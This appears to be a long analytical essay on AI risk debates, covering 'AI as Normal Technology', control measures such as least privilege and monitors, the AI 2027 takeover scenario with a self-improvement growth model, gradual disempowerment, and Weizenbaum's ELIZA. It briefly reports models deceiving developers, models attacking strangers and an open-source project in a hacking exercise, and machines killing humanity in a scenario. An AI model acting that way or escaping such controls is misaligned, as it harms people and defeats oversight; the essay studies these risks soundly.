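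"AI as Normal Technology" separates the *invention* of new methods, such as language models, from *innovation*, which turns methods into products, and from the *adoption* and *diffusion* of those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rearranged whole factories around production lines, and retrained and reorganised their workers to match.

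The need for safety also slows the development of useful AI. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Exam results hide this gap between capability and useful work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests the recall and use of legal knowledge far more than the judgement lawyers need to prepare a case.

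Fast adoption would count against the essay. By one estimate, 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer, and that hours of use matter more than the number of users. They also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but that judgement dated quickly. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

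Narayanan and Kapoor are even less interested in machine thinking than Floridi. They regard "intelligence" as too vague to measure on one scale and ask instead about *power*, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI would escape control only if its growing capability brought it growing power and it then used that power against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow capability, so they concentrate on giving the machine good aims, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting the power.

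They recommend methods that engineers already use. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. Monitors alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. They think that having a person approve every action is usually a mistake, because the person soon starts approving everything.

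Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on cutting off a superintelligence's resources or switching it off, since by Bostrom's definition it would far exceed humans at planning and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no such machine is coming. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and that good human forecasters are already near that limit. These are risky predictions that anyone can check, and if they turn out to be wrong, much of the case for easy control fails. Apart from the aubergine, Floridi offered no predictions of this kind.

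The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise gives this approach mixed support. Least privilege would have prevented the attacks on strangers, because the models could not have reached them without internet access. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code provided the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But the institute, which employs specialists in dangerous AI, still gave the models more access than was safe, and ordinary companies will probably do worse.

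Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discipline such companies, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, which had a careful safety culture, became the leader in self-driving cars, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and closed. They admit that social media turned out differently. Harms were hard to trace to a particular feed, so companies faced few consequences, and regulators were slow to act. The essay leaves out military AI. It is also less reassuring about *well-controlled* AI that makes money while people slowly lose their influence.

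### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misuse. A criminal who wants to steal a company's passwords might ask a model to write a persuasive email to one of its employees. The model cannot distinguish this request from a marketing request, because the criminal does not reveal the rest of the plan. Training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. They would put most of the effort into email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against fraud committed without AI.

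They call the general policy *resilience*. Governments cannot foresee every harm, so they should make society better at absorbing shocks and recovering from them. The original essay proposed resilience mainly as an answer to possible catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that they should have given it a larger role against more diffuse harms as well. Hardly anyone had predicted that chatbots would flatter some vulnerable users into delusions, and the wave of AI election manipulation that many people expected did not arrive.

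The policy is useful whether or not AI is normal, as long as society has time to recover. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes drastic restrictions on AI development because they would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. In that case, its authors expect harms that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality, and they see no need for a new account of why harming people is wrong.

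*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too readily from AI's gradual effects that it is a normal technology. Effects may arrive gradually "at first" and then stop being gradual. The history of electricity cannot rule this out, because electricity could not do the research to improve itself, as AI might.

### A loop inside the company

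That possibility is the subject of *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) summarises its central idea as a loop in which AI and AI research strengthen each other. A fictional company uses its models to speed up its research, each generation helps to build the next, and by the end of 2027 the machines far surpass people. Robot-run factories follow in 2028. In one of the two endings, the machines no longer need humanity and kill nearly everyone.

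The scenario directly challenges the argument from slow adoption. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise, but the loop requires only one adopter, an AI company whose staff understand the technology better than anyone and can use a new model the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain in their guide that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. This reply works only if "deployment" includes a company's private use of its own models. In that case, the first risky deployment could happen where customers and regulators cannot see it.

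Kokotajlo's record supports both sides. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". He has acknowledged that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction. He also has a reason to distrust the machines as they improve. Prospect magazine quotes him as saying that developers were already catching their models saying things the models seemed to know were false.

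A little mathematics shows what would have to be true for the loop to explode. Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let *S* be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing. Suppose that *S* = *Rʳ*, so that each doubling of total research produces *r* doublings of efficiency. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research then accumulates in proportion to efficiency, and with suitable units

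d*R*/d*t* = *Rʳ*.

It follows that d*S*/d*t* = *rS*^(2 − 1/*r*), and that each doubling of *S* takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. Successive doublings therefore get shorter if *r* is greater than 1 and longer if it is less than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
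| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 6 months | about 52 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 15 months | 24 months | about 35 years |

With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. The doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.79...), or about 58 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something would slow the process down before then. The worry is how far it would get first. With *r* = 0.75, AI improves itself forever without an explosion, so we can conclude very little about whether there will be an explosion just because AI contributes to AI research.

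The assumption that AI does *all* the research matters just as much. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, a project that took 100 days takes 28 days (20 + 8), which is only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be five times as fast. *AI 2027* allows for this. There, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer speed up the company's progress in algorithms only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and the explosion comes later, when AI takes over the remaining work too.

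### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the Vanderbilt philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticizes this kind of growth assumption. He is willing to suppose that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it exceeded ours as much as ours exceeds that of mice.

Ordinary exponential growth would hardly be explosive. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years still takes twenty. In Bostrom's best-known model, intelligence grows much faster. It doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he recalls a similar claim that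 failed. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve of this shape to world population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued to hold only because companies kept spending more on research.

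These examples show that progress gets harder, but *r* can still be above 1. Over those 43 years, chip companies came to need about eighteen times as much yearly effort to keep up the pace, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times. If total effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, *r* was around 5. A machine that could do all the work of chip research might therefore have improved explosively for a while, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

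Thorstad answers that transistors are not intelligence. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 33 million times in fifty years, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He is equally cautious about Chalmers's argument that small differences in ability can lead to very large differences in results. Turing, for example, was only somewhat cleverer than the average person, but he helped to invent the computer. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad objects that one such case cannot show that the pattern would continue at every higher level of ability.

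He shows that the defenders of an explosion have to argue for a high *r* rather than assume it, but he does not show that *r* is low. Neither does El Louadi, who points out that yearly gains on a popular exam for language models fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose nearly fivefold. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached full marks.

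### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026 people could look for the loop as well as argue about it. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

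The example of the 28-day project would lead one to expect this. Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run with limited computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn 2026) tested that ability in AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. By this measure, the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

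*TasteVal* is the more worrying result, because it concerns a part of research that faster coding does not improve. If a shortage of computing power for experiments is holding research back, a model that learns more from each experiment eases that shortage directly. But it would be wrong to put the three-month doubling time into the growth model, because people were also spending more on training the models that year, and we can't tell from the figure how much of the improvement the models produced themselves. The models also worked on eight problems that someone else had chosen.

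Agents have done much worse when given more of the job. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results anyone can easily verify, where AI has improved very quickly, and long, messy tasks where success is a matter of judgement. *TasteVal* suggests that the gap may be narrower for choosing experiments than for producing a whole piece of research.

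Google DeepMind's position changed within weeks. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. This is the process in which AI helps to build its successors. He may have meant something weaker than an intelligence explosion, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress that is not accelerating. Floridi advised in 2015 that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with a financial reason to say yes. That advice also applies here, so outsiders need measurements that do not come from the companies.

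### The missing quadrant

One purpose of STABL is to supply them. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced this non-profit research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Many heads of AI companies take only the transformation seriously. STABL's founders say the same of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put their hopes in slowing down AI development. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to fit AI to existing professions and rules. The founders take both seriously and complain that too few others do.

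Much of this was already in the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that AI could be transformative and said that human institutions would set the pace. The biggest change concerns self-improvement. In 2025 they allowed that it might happen but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely. They also considered the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. The new organisation expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It plans to repeat its tests regularly with better models to get early warning.

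They have also become less satisfied with existing institutions. In the earlier essay, they argued that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. In the later one, they call for "dramatic institutional change" and criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In medicine, enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

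Speeding up trials in this way would also weaken one of the brakes that "AI as Normal Technology" relies on to keep AI's effects gradual. A reasonable reply is that a society should choose which brakes to keep, and that a slow drug trial is a poor defence against a dangerous machine. Resilience, which the paper calls the most neglected defence against AI risks, would be a better one.

It takes time to build, though, and early warning may not leave enough. In the growth model with *r* = 1.5, AI takes about 40 months to become 32 times as efficient, then less than 13 months to do so again. A government that began reforming its hospitals, power grids and regulators only when the second rise started would have about a year to finish.

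## Gradual disempowerment: a catastrophe without a hostile mind or a sudden leap

Slow progress in AI would give governments more time to prepare, but people could still lose control of their societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen through a long series of sensible decisions. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply. No person or machine tries to take power from humanity, but people eventually have so little influence over the economy, culture and the state that they cannot get it back.

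### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that today's institutions broadly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

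Most people have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence over what companies produce.

Culture has depended on people too. A sect that persuades its members to starve themselves soon dies out, which limits the harm its ideas can do. If AI systems could write, spread and refine ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading even after it had ruined its human followers.

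States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that his guards will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues use *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

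### A state that stops taxing wages

If a government gets 80 of every 100 crowns of revenue from taxing wages, a training programme that costs 2 crowns and raises wages by 5 per cent brings in 4 crowns of extra tax. The finance minister has a reason to support the programme even if he cares nothing about the students. If AI then takes over most of the work, wage taxes might provide only 10 crowns, with the companies that own the machines paying the other 90. The same programme would still cost 2 crowns but bring in only half a crown. Parents might still want it, but the treasury would no longer have a financial reason to pay for it.

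Citizens also lose ways of putting pressure on the government. A general strike used to cut off most of its revenue and now costs it little. Automated surveillance lets the police break up a protest before it grows, and drones replace officers who might have refused orders to act against a crowd that included their relatives. AI systems draft the laws, and ministers who cannot follow the details use other AI systems to explain them. The country still holds elections, but any party that wants to restrict the machines has to threaten the source of 90 of every 100 crowns in government revenue.

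The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues object that it shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens would lose the leverage they had from funding the government, which could instead threaten to cut off their income. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on the media that shape what voters want. As citizens lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder for them to regain it in the others.

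The comparison with oil states is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one. But it still taxes its workers and needs them, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that needed almost nobody.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in government. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

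### How small failures add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route to catastrophe, called *accumulative* risk. A series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from *decisive* risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Bostrom's superintelligent machine is the standard example of decisive risk.

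Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Society has survived each of these problems so far. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust any source of news begin to riot. Governments that might once have cooperated go to war.

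Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain why the damage is greater than the sum of the separate problems. A disruption spreads through connections, feedback amplifies it, and at some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. A simple model shows how this can work. Suppose that each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is less than 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

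1 + *R* + *R*² + ... = 1/(1 − *R*).

The total is 2 when *R* = 0.5, 10 when *R* = 0.9, and 50 when *R* = 0.98. Adding 0.08 to *R* makes little difference in a robust society but multiplies the damage fivefold in a fragile one. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how close the world is to such a threshold. People can also lower *R*, for instance by installing backup generators.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

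Everyone would notice the catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes. Kulveit and colleagues describe one that might involve no crash, and economic output could keep growing throughout it.

### What the arguments assume about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all the work people do, at a competitive price, and that people will adopt it. "Nearly all" is a demanding condition, because institutions will still need people as long as only people can do some important jobs. Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen with less capable machines, but only if human criminals and propagandists misuse them.

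Neither argument requires machines to be conscious, to understand anything in the full sense, or to be malicious. Thinking in the functional sense is enough, so people could lose influence even if Searle is right about computers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems need not even act as agents, because individuals and institutions following their own incentives can drive the process. It does not require an intelligence explosion either. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay the loss of influence but would not necessarily prevent it.

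People might begin to lose influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them let the AI make the value judgements, important work could drift away from what people value even though a person signs off on all of it.

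### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who defended the intentional stance, had already warned about this kind of dependence in *The Singularity* (Dennett, 2015). He compared the fear of a machine takeover to an urban legend and thought the more pressing danger was that people were about to hand control of civilisation to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step makes sense when someone takes it. There is little reason to do long sums on paper with a calculator to hand, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit.

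Dennett accepted that these machines can do their jobs well without understanding them, an ability he called *competence without comprehension*. According to a review of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in The New York Review of Books, he thought most of what living things do to survive is of this kind. Bacteria and trees cope very well without comprehending anything. The danger comes when people see competence and assume comprehension, as when an employer expects a model to count mugs reliably because it can prove theorems.

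Dennett therefore set two conditions for handing over the drudgery of thought: people must not delude themselves about what the machines understand, and they must maintain their own skills. AI has improved greatly since 2015, so his warning about giving machines authority "far beyond their competence" now applies to fewer tasks. But the better a machine is, the less practice its users get, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

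The philosopher Nir Eisikovits centres his 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Is an Existential Threat*, on this loss. He calls the danger "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argues that people are creatures who make judgements, about whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and that they will get worse at it as they do it less. Humanity would survive, but its way of life would be poorer.

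Eisikovits also dismissed catastrophic scenarios because AI could perform only specific tasks and was far from making complicated plans of its own. That argument is now out of date, as Claude Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project shows, but his claim about human judgement does not depend on it.

BBC Science Focus' *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that’s not the big threat* goes further and argues that AI is more dangerous if it cannot think. The article imagines aliens who offer humanity a choice. They will either invade, or leave after replacing everyone with doubles who eat, talk and work but never have an independent thought. The article warns that people are turning themselves into these doubles by letting machines think for them. But the danger comes from people no longer thinking for themselves, and they could stop just as easily if the machines did think.

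Losing abilities could also make people's loss of power permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegation weakens human abilities, and how people without those abilities can no longer contest the machines' decisions. If the government in the imaginary country stops a woman's income by mistake, she can appeal only if somebody can still read the law well enough to challenge the decision of the system that applied it.

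### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures the doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

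But something other than lost skill might explain the drop, because the study wasn't randomized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

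Randomised trials give firmer evidence about learning. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. An AI tutor designed to guide students through problems without simply giving them the solution raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not lower exam scores.

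*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect after only about ten minutes of help, in trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that supplied answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often.

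Two workplace trials suggest the same thing. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a trial of 52 software developers, those with AI help later scored lower on comprehension. Developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of simply delegating the work avoided the loss, but they chose to use it that way, so they may have been keener to learn in the first place. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. It improved their work, but afterwards they were no better than the others at answering technical questions without it.

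These four trials mostly show people failing to learn something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that several of them do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. The trials also provide little evidence about the broad judgement that concerns Eisikovits. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing their skills, but these figures measure worry rather than actual skill loss.

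The guided tutor's success suggests that better design can prevent much of the harm. But a company under pressure to finish work quickly has little reason to buy a tool that makes its employees do the thinking. Kulveit and colleagues expect incentives like this to displace people.

### Can owners and voters still steer?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that humanity would lose control of the economy. It argues that people own the machines, so the profits go to people. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners could also ask trustworthy AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. The likely result would be a small and very powerful elite. The critique guesses that total human disempowerment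 is roughly ten times less likely than such an elite, or than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, if engineers learn to align AI reliably.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a nominal owner may have little real control. He gave the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had considerable influence over customs duties and could spend the money, but today officials collect it in his name and he has almost no say. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which makes their history look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

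Another objection in the critique is that presidents and company directors have no clear reason to let their own AI systems push them aside. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution more than any person in it, but he does not explain why the people in charge would fail to notice and change its instructions. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that every human would lose power. It is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens of the imaginary country, who have neither wages nor shares.

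People might have shares if the government acted early. The critique suggests giving everyone capital and letting them spend only the returns, so that nobody depends on a new state payment each year. This would be better than a basic income, but people would still need courts willing to protect their shares.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a risk that does not depend on AI systems colluding against humanity. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control and expects checks and balances to last. It argues that societies rarely unite to exploit a lone individual, even though he would have almost no bargaining power against them, and that American and Chinese AI systems are also unlikely to collude against humanity. But rivalry between America and China gives each government a stronger reason to hand decisions to faster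 machines. The lone individual may also be safe partly because society needs people like him, and AI could remove that protection.

### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kasirzadeh and the Kulveit group both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people also notice what is happening to them, form movements, change laws and refuse to use technologies. He compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. He expects the approach of powerful AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before it arrives.

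This gap in both scenarios makes a steady, uninterrupted loss of human power less likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country which restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, and that companies will look for ways around any costly rule. They propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing its revenue and building AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

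The main difficulty with waiting is that people lose leverage as their reasons to use it grow. Strikes, for example, lose most of their power once employers no longer need workers. Workers might also take several years of pay rises as proof that the warnings were wrong. In a simplified economic model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

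### Is losing influence an existential catastrophe?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowered humans might remain numerous and prosperous, and that their disempowerment would be permanent only if they had also lost every realistic means of reversing it. A long period of weak democracy falls far short of that condition. Neither the evidence on skills nor the example of oil states comes close to showing that AI would cause such a permanent loss.

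Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss for humanity to become powerless, even if people lived comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it chose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees. It argues that well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and ill-informed people, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Handing over power deliberately would at least be a choice, which the citizens in the imaginary country never made.

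Whether disempowerment wrongs contented citizens depends on what makes it bad. Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions by how well they satisfy human preferences, and explicitly leave aside whether those institutions are just. By that standard, contented citizens have little to complain about. Eisikovits would object that they had lost abilities essential to a human life. The dignity objection to becoming wards of the machines would apply even if they had kept those abilities.

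## Weizenbaum and ELIZA: tasks a computer ought not to be given

Someone who cares about dignity could object to machines running public institutions even if they ran them well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the same kind of objection to machines that practise psychotherapy. In 1976 he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, however well the computers might do them. His view came partly from how people had reacted to ELIZA, a program he had written.

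### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. ELIZA took its keywords and rules from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who largely reflected patients' statements back to them.

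Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me." ELIZA looks up each word in its list of keywords and finds "you". One of the rules for that keyword is the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This template divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The corresponding reply rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA replaces the 3 with the third part of the sentence, "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

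Any word could replace "hate", including a nonsense word. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks how long the speaker has been "very unhappy". ELIZA therefore did not understand English even in the functional sense.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says that her boyfriend "made me come here." Much later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then adds, "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and fell back on a stored phrase, though its question reads like a therapist's insight.

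Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy for ELIZA because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the insight she credits the psychiatrist with is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation." *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people and machines communicate, although he later called it a caricature of a therapist.

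### The secretary and the psychiatrist

Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to lose its magic once people knew how it worked. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) recounts how she typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists other reactions that shocked him. Some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language, and some therapists suggested automating therapy.

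The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had developed a similar program, made that suggestion with two colleagues in 1966. They thought a single computer could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. They also described the human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker". This disturbed Weizenbaum more than the program did. He wondered what a psychiatrist who could say such a thing thought he was doing when he treated a patient.

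### Can and ought

Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that engineers can find out whether a computer is able to do a task, but not whether people ought to let it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes his conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The word "now" makes this rule provisional, because it could change if somebody learned how to make computers wise, though some of his other objections were permanent.

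One of Weizenbaum's arguments starts from the difference between calculation and judgement. A judge in a custody case can calculate how far each parent lives from the school. But he needs judgement to decide whether a girl who says she wants to live with her father really means it, and he draws on having been a child himself. Weizenbaum thought people gain this kind of understanding from having bodies, depending on others as infants and loving someone, and that they cannot put all of it into words. He recalled how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children and understand each other in silence. A computer might reach the correct verdict, he wrote, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

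The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples of decisions Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers. It adds that he was especially worried because nobody can fully understand a large AI program. An engineer may know how Deep Blue works and still be unable to explain why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

Weizenbaum called "obscene" any project that would substitute a computer for a person in work that involves respect, understanding and love. He put Colby's proposal in this category and rejected it as immoral whether or not it was feasible. He also opposed technologies with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, unless they met a pressing need that could not readily be met in another way. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for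 eavesdropping.

### Would it matter if the machine understood?

The objection to computer judges depends on machines lacking human understanding in the full sense. Weizenbaum set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he held that its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would learn about the world through different experiences from ours. If a machine did come to know shame and grief from its own experience, this objection would be much weaker. The complaint that ELIZA deceived people would also be much weaker if applied to such a machine, since a patient who felt understood by it would be right.

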